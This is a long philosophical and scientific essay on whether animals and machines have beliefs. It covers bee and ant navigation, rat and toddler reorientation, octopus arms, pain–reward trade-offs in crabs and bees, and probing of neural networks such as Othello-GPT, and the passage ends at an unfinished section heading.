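Researchers can test whether an animal or machine revises its stored information, how freely it recombines the parts of that information, and whether it can match words to things. *What it means when animals have beliefs* (Ruhr-Universität Bochum, 2020) describes a similar proposal by Tobias Starzak and Albert Newen, who offer four criteria for investigating animal beliefs. The first is that the animal uses information about the world flexibly.

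No experiment could settle other parts of the dispute. Even if we knew exactly how Fido forms, uses and corrects his picture of the yard, Davidson could still refuse to call it belief because Fido doesn't know that it is a picture, and McDowell could refuse because Fido can't defend it. Stich says the disagreement isn't about what animals are like. Hattiangadi and Schoubye's demand is partly testable, since it depends on which internal states lead a model to use a word, but whether to call those states intentions is again partly a choice.

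How we define belief should depend on what we want the word for. If we want to know whether someone deserves criticism for reaching a careless conclusion, it makes sense to ask, as McDowell does, whether they can appreciate reasons. To predict where Fido will dig, we only need to know what information he has, what he wants, and whether he can combine the two.

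## Whether navigating insects combine what they know

Researchers have argued for forty years about how freely a bee can combine what it knows about places. Randolf Menzel and his colleagues think the bee builds this knowledge into a cognitive map, which it consults when deciding where to go. Rüdiger Wehner and his colleagues think the information stays in separate systems, each of which produces its own steering direction.

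Wehner and Menzel trained under the same mentor, and in 1990 they agreed that neither ants nor honeybees have a map. Menzel later changed his mind. According to *The cognitive map debate in insects* (Dhein, 2023), the two camps largely agree about what would count as a map but disagree about the evidence, partly because they use different methods and study different animals. Wehner worked on desert ants, which walk, and Menzel on honeybees, which fly.

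### Three ways of finding a place

Suppose an ant walks 30 metres east from her nest and then 40 metres north. If she adds the two stretches together, she knows the nest is √(30² + 40²) = 50 metres away, about 37 degrees west of due south. If she then walks 30 metres west, the nest is 40 metres due south. Keeping track of the nest's position in this way is called path integration. It requires a compass, which insects get from the sky, and a measure of distance, which desert ants get by counting steps. Cheng describes path integration in *How to navigate without maps* as running continuously in the background, so the result is available whenever the ant needs it.

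If someone moves an ant from a feeder to unfamiliar ground, the ant walks the distance and direction that would have taken her home from the feeder, then searches for the nest. Small errors add up over a long walk, so even an undisturbed ant usually has to search a little at the end.

Insects can use landmarks to find their way. An insect can remember the view from its nest and move so that what it sees matches that memory more and more closely. It can also learn to head in a particular direction when it reaches a familiar landmark on a route.

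Honeybees also use the waggle dance to signal where food is. If the sun is in the south-east and a dancer's waggle run points 45 degrees to the left of vertical, the food is due east. According to *Path integration and optic flow in flying insects*, the time she spends waggling increases roughly in proportion to the distance to the food, although bees waggle longer for the same distance in some landscapes than in others.

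In *The Waggle Dance as an Intended Flight*, Menzel (2019) asks what bees learn from following the dance. They might learn only an instruction, such as "fly 400 metres east", or they might learn that there is food at a certain place in a landscape they know. Either would get a bee from the hive to the food, but only the second would help her if she started from somewhere else.

### Gould's shortcut and the lake

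In 1986, James Gould reported an experiment of this kind. He caught bees as they left the hive for a feeder they knew, carried them in the dark to a place from which they couldn't see the feeder, and let them go. They flew towards the feeder rather than in the direction they would have taken from the hive. Gould concluded that bees store the relative positions of landmarks as a map and can use it to work out new routes.

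Wehner and Menzel tried similar experiments and couldn't reproduce the result. Dhein reports that Fred Dyer, who by one account had carried out the original experiments as Gould's student, also repeated them. Dyer's bees took the shortcut only if the release site had a view of landmarks they knew from their usual flights to the feeder. A bee can head for a landmark she recognises without knowing where it is relative to anything else.

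Gould also reported that bees reject dances for places where food could not be. Researchers trained foragers to a feeder in a boat and gradually moved the boat onto a lake. The foragers danced for the feeder, but the bees that followed their dances apparently did not try to go there, as if they had checked the location against a mental map and found that it was on water. When Wray and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2008, the bees that followed the dances did leave the nest to look for the food.

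This removed an attractive piece of evidence for a map, but it isn't strong evidence against one. A bee could know that the dance pointed into a lake and go anyway, because the dancer had just come back with food.

### Following displaced bees by radar

For a long time, researchers could observe only the direction a bee left in and the time she got home. In 2000, Menzel and colleagues used these measures to compare bees trained at a fixed feeder with bees trained at one that circled the hive every three hours. The second group had no single route to learn. When the researchers released these bees somewhere unexpected, they got home much faster than predicted, even on their first attempt.

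The bees had probably learned the area before they started foraging. Young bees make orientation flights in different directions, and after four to six flights they know the land within about 500 metres of the hive. Menzel reports that foragers released within that distance got home, while those released further away were lost.

Radar then allowed researchers to track bees fitted with small transponders across open country. *Navigation outside of the box* (Jacobs and Menzel, 2014) describes bees that had been feeding 200 metres east of their hive. Researchers caught them as they were about to fly home and released them 300 metres north or south of the hive. Bees displaced like this usually first fly the route that would have taken them home from the feeder, in this case 200 metres west. They then search in loops before flying straight to a place they know.

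*Navigation and dance communication in honeybees* (Menzel, 2023) reports that about two thirds of the displaced bees flew directly to the hive, and the others flew to the feeder first and then home. Only a tenth of the bees that went via the feeder landed there. The ground was flat, with a nearly level skyline and no tall landmarks near the hive or the feeder to aim for.

The direct flights home don't require a map. While exploring, a bee could have learned that when she sees a certain field boundary, home is to the south. The flights to the feeder are harder to explain without one, because she had never flown there from that side, so she had no reason to have learned the way.

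Menzel and colleagues also anaesthetised bees for six hours, which slowed or stopped their internal clocks and so disrupted their use of the sun as a compass. The bees flew off course at first, as expected, but still got home as fast as other bees. Critics suggested that the bees had used slight variations in the skyline, or that their clocks had quickly reset. Menzel rejects both explanations. Even if he is right, the experiment shows only that bees can get home using landmarks on the ground, which they could do by remembering which way to fly from each one.

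In another experiment, bees learned to visit a feeder, which the researchers left empty for two or three days. The bees then followed dances for a second site, the same distance from the hive but 30 or 60 degrees to one side. The third column of this table gives the distance between the sites, which is 2 × (distance from hive) × sin(half the angle).

| Distance of each site from the hive | Angle between them | Distance between them | What bees did after visiting one site |
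| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 650 m | 30° | 336 m | Flew across to the other |
| 650 m | 60° | 650 m | Returned to the hive |
| 300 m | 30° | 155 m | Flew across to the other |
| 300 m | 60° | 300 m | Flew across to the other |

Bees that had followed more than 15 rounds of dancing went first to the new site the dance indicated, while those that had followed fewer went to their old feeder. A bee that flew from the old feeder to the new site was taking a shortcut to a place she knew about only from another bee. She seems to have put both places on the same mental map.

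### Shortcuts without a map

Cruse and Wehner built their simulated insect to show that such behaviour doesn't require a map. The insect subtracts a running total from a stored location, as it does on trips to food and back. Its other parts restrict which information can steer it on a given trip.

| Part of the network | What it contains | When it can steer the insect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Path integrator | The insect's current distance and direction from the nest | On any trip, unless a landmark memory is active |
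| Food memories | The location of each food site relative to the nest | Only through the path integrator, on the way out to that site |
| Route landmarks | A direction to take from each landmark | Only on the trip where the insect learned it |
| Nest and food landmarks | A remembered view of each place | Only when the insect is heading for that place |
| Search | Random turns | When path integration puts it near its nest but it hasn't found it |

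The motivation network contains pairs of units that inhibit each other, so only one unit in each pair can stay active. The pairs represent foraging or staying in the nest, going out or going home, and visiting site A or site B. A landmark memory becomes active only if the units for its direction of travel (out or home) and its food site are both active.

When several memories are active at once, the strongest normally sets the direction. A route landmark's influence starts at full strength, falls to half over the next ten steps, and ends after fifteen. This lets a newly recognised landmark replace an older one. Once a landmark's influence ends, path integration takes over again.

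Suppose site A is 100 metres east of the nest and site B is 100 metres north. The insect walks to A and finds nothing there. The unit for A weakens and the unit for B wins. The path integrator subtracts the running total, 100 metres east, from the location of B, 100 metres north, which gives 141 metres north-west. The insect walks straight to B along a route it has never taken. It doesn't need to compare the stored locations of A and B, because walking to A has already made its running total equal to A's location.

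The same arithmetic explains how some bees flew across to a site they had learned about from a dance, provided bees store such a location in the same form as one they have visited. It also explains why they need no landmarks on the way. The network can explain why other bees went back to the hive if bees switch to another site only when the remaining distance is short enough.

Cruse and Wehner also simulated a displaced bee. It flew the distance and direction that would have taken it home from the feeder, searched until it found a landmark it knew from homeward trips, and followed the direction stored with that landmark. Cruse and Wehner suggest that in the bees that flew to the feeder before going home, the units for going out and going home were both active and alternated, though they admit they don't know why both would be active. This is a weak point, because they add this assumption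 only to explain the flights that most suggest a map.

Researchers also disagree about what makes a hypothesis simple. Cruse and Wehner think we should reject the hypothesis that insects have a map if a network without one can do the same things. Dhein reports Menzel's reply that nobody knows which would be simpler for a bee's brain. Menzel adds that the model's settings come from walking ants, whereas a bee flying several metres up can see how fields, paths and trees are laid out. He is right that we shouldn't assume bees work like ants, but a better view of the landscape only gives a bee more to remember. It doesn't show that she stores it all together.

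### What the simplest models leave out

Barbara Webb, who builds robots based on insects, has proposed an even simpler "base model" with three parts: a path integrator, stored locations, and a memory for views. The insect stores what it sees while facing along its route, and later turns until the scene looks as familiar as possible, which points it the right way. It doesn't have to recognise any particular landmark, and it doesn't know which view comes next or where it was when it stored each one. All three parts influence steering, by varying relative amounts.

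The model already includes a kind of map, because the insect stores the locations of all its food sites relative to the same nest and compass. But the model doesn't link these locations to what the insect sees, so although the insect can use a view to decide which way to turn, it can't use one to work out where it is.

Some results suggest that bees do have such a connection. In 1981, Dyer and Gould found that bees foraging under cloud still danced in the right direction, apparently by remembering how the landscape was oriented relative to the sun's path. In 2008, Towne and Moscrip had bees find a feeder under cloud after the landmarks had in effect rotated. The bees' dances matched the old arrangement of landmarks and sky. This connection links views to compass directions, though not to distances.

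Other results fit the base model better. Researchers have caught bees leaving the hive and released them in familiar territory, but the bees did not head directly for their feeder, though a bee with a map should be able to. Ants don't seem to correct their running total when they reach a familiar place on their way. They reset it only after entering the nest.

The best evidence for the map may come from Wang and colleagues (2023). They let bees follow dances for a feeder 388 metres from the hive, caught them on the way out, and released them at one of five other sites. Menzel reports that the bees first used the distance and direction given in the dance, then searched towards the real location of the food. Their first flights, however, differed between release sites. *Honey Bees Extract Map Coordinates from the Dance* describes the search as biased towards the true location and away from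 where the danced instruction would have taken them.

In the base model, a displaced bee should search around the place where the dance's instruction took her. She could use landmarks to get home, but she hasn't learned the way from there to the site the dance indicated. Some of the bias might still come from bees trying to go home, if the hive and the food lay in similar directions from where they were searching. But this could explain all of the bias only if the release sites were an unfortunate choice.

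### Remembering the way home

A study of bumblebees by Patel and colleagues suggests how an insect might connect places and locations without a single map. Bees with clipped wings walked around an arena 1.5 metres across, with a feeder sunk into its centre and polarised light overhead as a compass. After three days of training, the researchers turned the light by 90 degrees. They then carried some bees directly to the feeder. Because these bees had not walked there, they had no running total of their movements to guide them home.

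The bees still walked in straight lines, mostly along the line that would have led to the hive under the old light. Polarised light looks the same when turned by 180 degrees, so the researchers could test only which line a bee chose, not which way it walked along that line. On their own, these bees' directions weren't reliably different from chance, but they did differ from those of bees that had walked to the feeder.

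In a clearer test, 13 bees learned by trial and error that the old direction no longer worked. Once a bee had got it right on two trips in a row, the researchers carried her to the feeder. This time most of the walks followed the new line. The bees also occasionally searched at the old hive position, so the new memory hadn't erased the old one.

Patel and colleagues suggest that a bee with memories like these could have a "vector map". Suppose a bee at site A remembers that home is 100 metres west of A and 100 metres south of site B. To get to B, she could add the way home from A to the reverse of the way home from B, which gives 100 metres west plus 100 metres north, or 141 metres north-west. Patel and colleagues didn't test whether bees can do this addition. If bees can, they could take the shortcut even if someone had carried them to A, which Cruse and Wehner's network couldn't do.

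More recent experiments leave the dispute open. In *Honeybees express foodward flight vectors after a detour*, Hadjitofi, Messerich and colleagues (2025) made bees leave the hive through a two-metre tunnel pointing up to 45 degrees away from the food. As soon as the bees came out, they turned back towards where the food should have been. Bees that knew about the food only from a dance did the same. This supports the idea, which had been in some doubt, that flying bees can combine path integration with a location learned from a dance.

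The detour was too short to show this conclusively. After a 45-degree detour, a bee that resumed her original compass direction would turn 45 degrees, while one heading for the food would turn 52. The bees' directions varied by far more than this 7-degree difference. When the same bees went through tunnels at different angles, their paths did seem to converge on one place, but there were only a few examples.

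Drone tracking at the University of Freiburg showed that individual bees follow their own routes to within centimetres, guided by landmarks (*Honey Bees Follow Personal Flight Routes With Incredible Precision, Study Finds*, Open Magazine, 2026). This may be why ordinary foraging reveals so little about whether bees have mental maps. A bee could follow her usual route out of habit while knowing much more about the landscape, just as a well-trained rat can press a lever out of habit while also knowing what it delivers.

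*Efficient robot navigation inspired by honeybee learning flights* (2026) describes Bee-Nav, a robot that learns to find home in a similar way. It makes a short flight around its starting point and uses path integration to train a small neural network, which then turns what the robot sees directly into a distance and direction home. If a bee had a network like this and could use its output to correct her running total, she could fly from anywhere she had explored to any food site she remembered. She would behave as if she had a map, although her brain would contain no picture of the landscape.

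### Whether belief needs a map

If Cruse and Wehner are right, an insect can use some of its information for several goals. It uses its running total to go home or to either food site. A honeybee can use the location of a feeder to fly there or to dance about it. These states are good candidates for beliefs. The landmark memories are much more like habits. When the insect sees a certain bush on the way home, it turns south, and it can't use that memory for anything else.

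If Menzel is right, the bee can tell where she is when she sees the bush. She can then use that information to go home, to go to her feeder, or to find a place she has learned about only from a dance. This would give her many more beliefs than the simpler insect, which would already have a few. A map also wouldn't be enough for belief, since an insect might have an excellent one but be able to use it only to get home.

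Dhein describes a philosophical dispute that depends on this distinction. Ruth Millikan has suggested that all of an insect's representations are "pushmi-pullyu" representations, which describe a situation and direct an action at the same time. Michael Rescorla objected that, according to current science, honeybees keep information and motivation cleanly separate. Dhein replies that Rescorla relied on Menzel's side and ignored models like Cruse and Wehner's, which don't. Dhein is right about the landmark memories in Cruse and Wehner's model, but its path integrator keeps the same running total whatever the insect wants, so even this model partly supports Rescorla.

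Both sides can also accept that bees combine a location learned from a dance with their own position. I think this is the most important finding for the question of belief. It is better support for Carruthers than his argument that separate modules would duplicate each other's work. It doesn't show that a bee can weigh different needs against each other, as bees do when they trade off heat against sugar.

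### An experiment that would separate the accounts

Cruse and Wehner's test would distinguish their network from a map by carrying an insect to an empty feeder while its running total is zero. But displaced bees often first fly the distance and direction they had in mind, so a bee might initially fail the test even if she had a map. A better test would combine the displacement with the experiment on two food sites.

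Suppose bees know a feeder 300 metres north of the hive, and then follow a few rounds of a dance indicating a site 150 metres north and 150 metres east of the feeder. Researchers catch them as they leave for the feeder and release them 300 metres east of the hive, on land they have explored. The bees fly 300 metres north and find nothing, because they are 300 metres east of the feeder.

| Where the bee wants to go next | Using path integration alone | Knowing where she really is |
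| --- | --- | --- |
| The danced site | 212 m north-east | 212 m north-west |
| The feeder | She is already there, so she searches | 300 m west |
| Home | 300 m south, to the release site | 424 m south-west |

A flight home to the south-west would be weak evidence, because the bee could be following a remembered landmark. A flight north-west would be much harder to explain unless she connects what she sees with the locations she has stored, since she has never been to the danced site. The researchers would need to displace other bees that had followed no dance, to check that nothing in the landscape attracts bees to the north-west. They would also need to track every bee from her first flight to know which routes she had already flown.

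To test whether a bee's goal affects where it flies, the researchers could put a dish of syrup where the displaced bees expect the feeder, but only for half of them. The bees that fill up should want to go home, and the others should want to try the danced site. If the first group flies south-west and the second north-west from the same spot, both are using the same information about their location for different goals. Either a single map or a vector map would allow this, but a vector map would do so only if bees can recall the way home from places where they have never fed.

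## Whether separate systems in one animal share information and needs

An animal may have to combine information from separate systems for tasks other than navigation. Researchers have also tested whether lost rats and toddlers use both the shape of a room and its colours, whether an octopus can use what a single arm senses, and whether crabs and bees weigh one need against another.

### Digging at the wrong end of the box

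In 1986, Ken Cheng reported that rats often look for food at the wrong end of a box, even when the two ends look and smell different. Cheng and Newcombe describe the procedure in *Geometry, Features, and Orientation in Vertebrate Animals*. The box was 120 by 60 centimetres, with a different texture in each corner and smells coming from two corners. A rat found seven pieces of sweet cereal on the floor and ate three before Cheng took it out of the room. He buried the rest at the same spot in an identical box, which he had turned to a new angle, and 90 seconds later he put the rat in to dig. All three rats often dug in the right place, but also often at the diagonally opposite point.

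The shape of the box doesn't distinguish these two places. If you face one corner of a rectangular room and a long wall is on your left, a long wall will also be on your left when you face the diagonally opposite corner. The textures and smells did distinguish the two places, and rats readily use such cues in other tasks. Margules and Gallistel later disorientated rats more thoroughly, and these rats dug equally often in both places. When the experimenters took the lid off and the rats could see the room outside, they usually went straight to the food.

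Cheng proposed that rats have a "geometric module", which works out which way they are facing using only the shape of their surroundings. This could be useful in the wild, since snow changes the colour of a hillside but not its overall shape.

*Modularity and development* (Hermer and Spelke, 1996) reports a similar test on 16 adults and 16 toddlers aged 18 to 24 months. Each watched someone hide an object in a corner of a room about 1.9 by 1.2 metres, then turned round several times without being able to see. The toddlers' parents carried them as they turned. The room was white in one condition and had one blue wall in the other. The table shows where people looked first on their first attempt in each condition.

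| Group and room | Right corner | Opposite corner | Other two corners |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adults, all white | 8 | 7 | 1 |
| Adults, one blue wall | 14 | 2 | 0 |
| Toddlers, all white | 6 | 7 | 3 |
| Toddlers, one blue wall | 6 | 7 | 3 |

The blue wall helped the adults but not the toddlers. The toddlers also failed to use a toy truck and a toy bear as landmarks, although some had just played with them. Children of this age can use colours to find their way when they aren't lost, so Hermer and Spelke concluded that information about the wall's colour didn't reach the process the toddlers used to work out which way they were facing.

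Spelke's group later suggested that language lets older children and adults combine the two kinds of information. In support of this, adults stopped using the coloured wall when they had to repeat speech aloud during the task.

### Learning to combine shape and colour

Animals without language can also combine shape and colour. Chicks and pigeons that had learned which corner held food rarely confused it with the opposite one. Even Cheng's rats came to prefer the correct corner when the food was always there, though they still often chose the opposite one. Toddlers used a coloured wall as a cue in a room of 8 by 12 feet, four times the area of Hermer and Spelke's. Cheng and Newcombe report that four-year-olds in a small room chose the correct corner 35% of the time and the opposite one 41% of the time, compared with 57% and 23% in a larger room. It is hard to see why language would help only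 in the larger room, but these results don't explain the effect of repeating speech.

Baratti and Sovrano (2023, *Two Are Better Than One*) trained 18 zebrafish to leave a white rectangular tank with one blue wall through a particular corner to reach food and companions. In earlier work, untrained fish had used the blue wall only if it was next to the correct corner. The trained fish learned to choose the correct corner at least 70% of the time, whether the blue wall was near it or far from it, after an average of about 66 trials. They replaced one fish that hadn't learned in time, so the result shows that zebrafish can combine the tank's shape with the blue wall to find the corner, but not that every zebrafish will.

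So the original claim, that a lost animal can use only shape, is false. Supporters of the module, including Lee and Spelke (2010), have defended a weaker claim, that the animal uses shape alone to work out which way it is facing but learns, through a separate system, to approach colours and objects near the goal. A fish could then find the right corner without either system having access to the other's workings, because the first would narrow the choice to two corners and the second would choose between them.

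An experiment on mice supports part of this account. Gagliardi, Normandin and colleagues (2024), in *Distinct neural mechanisms for heading retrieval and context recognition in the hippocampus*, trained 14 mice in two rectangular boxes of the same shape but with different patterns on their walls. The food was in a corner with the long wall on the right in one box and on the left in the other. Over three days, about 75% of the mice's first digs were on the correct diagonal for the box they were in, so they were using the patterns to tell the boxes apart. But on the first day, they didn't use the same patterns for another part of the search, telling one end of a box from the other.

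By the second day, the mice chose the right corner more often than the opposite one. Gagliardi and colleagues recorded cells in the hippocampus, a brain area involved in navigation. Most of the cells still lined up with the shape of the box, but the cells' firing rates came to reflect both shape and pattern. The researchers conclude that the map guiding the mice isn't modular.

There may never have been a barrier between the systems. An animal may use every cue but give more weight to those that have proved reliable. The mice could see at once that the boxes had different patterns, but might have needed more experience to trust a pattern as a guide to direction. This would account for their improvement with practice, which is hard to explain if they relied on a module that can't take in colour at all.

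Other evidence suggests that the brain does handle shape and landmarks at least partly separately. *Spatial Impairment and Memory in Genetic Disorders* compares two kinds of mice bred to model human genetic disorders. One kind could use the shape of the surroundings but didn't learn to use a landmark, and the other learned to use the landmark but didn't improve at using shape. Separate mechanisms can still contribute to one decision. Cheng and Newcombe suggest testing this by making shape indicate one place and a landmark another. An animal that searches halfway between them must be combining the two cues. If it goes to one place and then the other, it might have competing modules or a single memory that matches neither place perfectly.

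### An octopus and its arms

An octopus has about 500 million neurons, and well over half of them are in its arms. In 2001, Germán Sumbre and colleagues cut the connection between the brain and an arm, then touched the arm or stimulated its nerve cord electrically. The arm extended much as an intact octopus's arm does when reaching for something. The brain can apparently start a reach without controlling every part of it.

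The arms also avoid grabbing one another without the brain having to track them all. Nir Nesher and colleagues found in 2014 that the suckers on severed arms, which stay active for about an hour, wouldn't grip an octopus arm unless it had been skinned. A chemical in the skin seems to prevent the suckers from attaching. Intact octopuses sometimes did seize a severed arm by the skin, so the brain can override this reaction.

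Some information in an octopus's arms may never become available for learning. In the 1960s, Martin Wells found that octopuses could learn to distinguish objects by texture but not by weight, even though their arms adjusted to the weight of what they held. Wells doubted that an octopus could combine what it saw with information about where its arms were.

Tamar Gutnick and colleagues tested this in 2011 with a transparent maze that had room for only one arm. The arm had to go up a tube and into one of three compartments, and a visual marker showed which one held food. Part of the route was above the water, so the octopus couldn't follow the taste of the food. Most of the animals learned to send an arm to the marked compartment. They may not have known exactly where the arm was, because an octopus could let the arm feel its way around and intervene only when it saw the arm near the marker.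 But it would still be using vision to guide the arm towards food.

In 2020, Gutnick and colleagues had octopuses reach for food with one arm through a Y-shaped maze they couldn't see into. Most learned which branch led to food, from either its direction or its texture. They could then find the food with arms they hadn't used for the task, which suggests that the learning wasn't confined to the trained arm. However, a ring of nerves also connects the arms to one another, so the information might have reached the new arms without the brain's help.

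On one view, an octopus has one set of beliefs rather than several. Its arms have a lot of skill, but so do the parts of your nervous system that keep you upright while you think about something else. The information that stops a sucker from gripping skin guides only that reaction, which isn't enough for belief. But when the octopus is hungry, it can use what it sees and what an arm feels to get food.

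Another possibility is that each octopus arm has some beliefs of its own, alongside those of the whole animal. An arm has far more neurons than a bee's brain, so we can't rule this out based on neuron count. But to have beliefs, the arm would need to use its information for different goals. Arms can grasp and reach without the brain, but that doesn't show that they use information this way, and there is no clear evidence that a severed arm wants anything.

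To apply the devaluation test, researchers could train one octopus arm to find crab in the rough branch of a maze and mussel in the smooth branch, then make the octopus ill after it eats crab somewhere else. If the arm went to the smooth branch the next time, before finding any food, it would be acting on the animal's new preference. If the arm kept going to the rough branch while the octopus refused crab it could see, the arm would seem to have a habit of its own. Neither result would show that the arm has beliefs. Current evidence better supports the view that an octopus has one set of beliefs and that its arms contain much information that never becomes part of that set.

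### Weighing one need against another

An animal's systems could share information without weighing one need against another. For example, the animal might always flee from pain, whatever it stood to lose. Robert Elwood and Mirjam Appel tested this in 2009 by giving hermit crabs small electric shocks inside their shells. Fewer crabs left if the shell was of a species they preferred. When the researchers increased the shock gradually, the crabs put up with a higher voltage before leaving a preferred shell.

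This could be because the two kinds of shell delivered the current differently. But most crabs in the first experiment stayed in their shells, and when the researchers then offered them a new one, those that had been shocked were more likely to move in and spent less time inspecting it first. A simple reflex would have ended with the shock, so the shock seems to have changed how much they wanted to move.

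In *Motivational trade-offs and modulation of nociception in bumblebees*, Gibbons, Versace and colleagues (2022) gave 41 bumblebees a choice between two feeders containing 40% sugar solution and two containing 10%, 20%, 30% or 40%, depending on the bee's group. The two pairs were different colours. After each bee had made five to ten trips, the researchers heated the first pair to 55°C.

When all four feeders had 40% sugar, the bees' visits to the first pair fell from 50% of the total to about 30% after that pair was heated. The weaker the sugar in the cool feeders, the more the bees used the hot ones. They also chose partly by colour or position. They landed without feeding an average of 2.45 times on their first trip and 1.09 times on their last, so they had learned not to test every feeder.

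Habit could explain some of this, because the heated stage always came second. Bees that had spent several trips learning that yellow feeders had the best sugar might have kept going to yellow for a while, whereas those that had found the same sugar everywhere had no reason to prefer either colour. Giving some bees the heated feeders first would test this. The evidence that heat changed the effect of the sugar was also fairly weak (p = 0.039).

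Even if the trade-off is real, the bees might have combined heat and sugar into one value when they learned about the feeders, not when they chose. Suppose each 10% of sugar adds one point and heat takes away two points. A bee could store only the total for each colour, much as a rat's habit system keeps one number for each lever. Researchers could test this by filling the nest's food stores overnight, so that sugar was worth only a quarter as much to the colony.

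| Feeder | Total at first | New total if the bee remembers sugar and heat separately | Stored total, if that is all the bee has |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hot, 40% sugar | 4 − 2 = 2 | 1 − 2 = −1 | 2 |
| Cool, 10% sugar | 1 | 0.25 | 1 |

A bee that remembered sugar and heat separately should go to the cool feeder on her first trip the next morning, while a bee that had stored only a total for each feeder should go back to the hot one. Only the first bee would be acting on both what she knew about the feeders and what the colony now needed.

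### Whether a trade-off needs a common scale

It is natural to explain a trade-off by supposing that the animal measures both needs on a common scale. A rule such as "always avoid heat" can't explain why a bee accepts heat for much better sugar but not for slightly better sugar. If heat and sugar both count towards one total, the explanation is easy. The same reasoning applies to honeybees in Asia that take account of both the quality of food and the risk from predators, as *In search of evidence for the experience of pain in honeybees* describes. (Researchers have also offered language models trade-offs of this kind.)

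But two separate drives can produce a trade-off by inhibiting each other. Suppose a crab has one drive to stay in its shell and another to escape. A good shell strengthens the first and a shock strengthens the second, and each suppresses the other in proportion to its own strength. The crab acts on the stronger drive. It will therefore take a stronger shock before leaving a better shell, though nothing in its brain represents how valuable the shell is or how bad the shock is.

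This explains the bees less easily. A drive to feed and a drive to escape could compete while a bee is at a hot feeder, but she would also have to take account of the sugar at the cool feeders, so the pull of each colour would need to compete with that of the other. That is possible, but the more such links we add, the closer we come to a system that compares all the options.

Testing several needs could distinguish between the two explanations. Suppose a bee will accept 5°C more heat for an extra 10% of sugar, and will fly 20 metres further for the same improvement. If she measures everything on one scale, she should also accept 5°C more heat to save 20 metres of flying. Separate links between pairs of drives wouldn't guarantee this. With six needs there are 15 pairs, and a common scale would let researchers predict ten of the trade-offs from the other five, if those were well chosen. If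 the predictions were right, the drives would be working as a common scale, even if mutual inhibition produced the behaviour.

If the predictions were wrong, the bee might still be combining her needs in one decision. Klein and Barron (2025), in *Phenomenal interface theory*, suggest that an insect's brain brings its senses, bodily state and memories into a common framework and estimates several kinds of value for each action. They doubt that the brain simply adds these values into one number. It might ignore small differences in sugar when the danger is serious. People also make inconsistent choices, and we don't conclude that they lack desires.

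### People who don't put their information together

People fail to combine their beliefs too. The philosopher David Lewis wrote in 1982 that he used to think Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east to west, that the nearby railway ran roughly north to south, and that the two were roughly parallel. He had used different beliefs on different occasions without noticing that they couldn't all be true. Adam Elga and Agustín Rayo give the example of someone who can't think of an English word ending in "mt" but knows how to spell "dreamt".

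The adults in Hermer and Spelke's white room are another example. On their first three attempts, they went to one of the two corners whose shape matched the hiding place 47 times out of 48. When the researchers asked 12 of them how they had chosen where to look, only one mentioned the shape of the room without prompting, and many thought they had searched at random. The room's shape had guided their search but wasn't available to them when they explained their choices.

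If people like these have beliefs, belief can't require complete integration. A defender of the architecture view could accept this but say that a believer must at least be *able* to combine the information. Lewis could correct his mistake once he noticed it, and anyone who hears the word "dreamt" can see that it answers the question. This condition is more reasonable, and the mice that learned to use the wall patterns seem to meet it. But it doesn't specify how much help or practice is allowed, and there is probably no exact answer.

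Whether a piece of information counts as a belief also depends on what it can be used for without being combined with everything else. Lewis could use his belief about Nassau Street to get to a shop, go home or direct a visitor, even while he was confused about the railway. Cheng describes desert ants that had learned to take one path to a feeder and another home. When Rüdiger Wehner and colleagues caught them just before they reached the nest with food and put them on their outward path, the ants searched as if they were lost. They had walked that path many times, but apparently couldn't use what they had learned there when they wanted to go home. This limitation is more serious than Lewis's confusion, and unlike his confusion, it is a reason to doubt that they had beliefs about the route in question.

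## Whether specialised circuits in a neural network share information

Desert ants apparently can't use what they learned on the way to a feeder when they want to go home. A neural network could be limited in the same way if one of its circuits held information that another needed but couldn't access. Researchers can read and change every number in a network, so they can test for this more directly than in an ant.

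### Reading a state and changing it

To train a probe, researchers need examples whose answers they already know. For example, to find out whether a network registers that a noun is plural, they feed it thousands of sentences, record its activations at one layer, and label each recording "singular" or "plural". The simplest kind of probe, a linear probe, multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results. Training adjusts the weights until the total is, say, positive for plurals and negative for singulars. The researchers then test the probe on new sentences, giving it only the network's activations.

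A probe may successfully decode information that the network does not use. Goldstein and Levinstein point out that a probe could learn the rules of Othello during its own training, then recover the list of moves from an Othello network's activations and compute the board state from those moves.

To test whether a language model uses the information recorded in its activations, researchers change the activations. After "I ate these", the model should assign a higher probability to "apples" than to "apple". If changing its record of "these" from plural to singular makes "apple" more likely, the model was using that record.

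Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, describe a related test that examines a model's mistakes. Suppose a model gives a singular subject a plural verb. If a probe indicates that the model represents the subject as plural, and correcting that representation makes the model choose the right verb, the model probably made the mistake because it misrepresented the subject. This matters for belief because beliefs can be false, so a belief-like state has to be able to misrepresent things.

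### The board inside Othello-GPT

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) probed and altered the Othello network described earlier, which they called Othello-GPT. In Othello, a player must trap a line of the opponent's discs between a new disc and another of their own, and the trapped discs change colour. The legal moves therefore depend on the colours of the discs, which a list of moves doesn't state. Li and colleagues trained one version of the network on 20 million games of random legal moves. Its top suggestion was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training.

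Their most accurate probes, with the 1.7% error rate, were small neural networks. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes, such a probe might have computed the board on its own. Li and colleagues partly addressed this possibility by training the same kind of probe on a network with random weights. That probe got about 26% of the squares wrong, so most of the original probes' success depended on something Othello-GPT had learned.

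Their interventions are stronger evidence. They picked a square and gradually adjusted the activations until the probe classified it as the other colour. In one example, the next layer reversed the change, so they repeated the adjustment at each later layer. They then compared the network's predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board, counting both the illegal moves it predicted and the legal moves it missed.

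*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) describes a simpler way to read and change the network's record of the board. Linear probes had error rates above 20% when telling black discs from white. But the network predicts moves for both players under the same rules, so it records each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent. Linear probes for "mine", "yours" and "empty" were up to 99.6% accurate. Nanda and colleagues could change a square in this record just by adding a fixed list of numbers to the activations at each layer.

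| Change to the board | Average errors if the network ignored it | Average errors after the intervention |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Li and colleagues: flip a disc in a position that legal play can reach | 2.68 | 0.12 |
| Li and colleagues: flip a disc in a position that legal play can't reach | 2.59 | 0.06 |
| Nanda and colleagues: flip a disc | 2.72 | 0.10 |
| Nanda and colleagues: remove a disc | 2.73 | 0.02 |

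The unreachable positions are especially useful because the network can't have been recalling what usually followed them in training. The finding also extends to other networks. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) tested seven language models on Othello and concluded that all of them learned the layout of the board.

### One board from many rules

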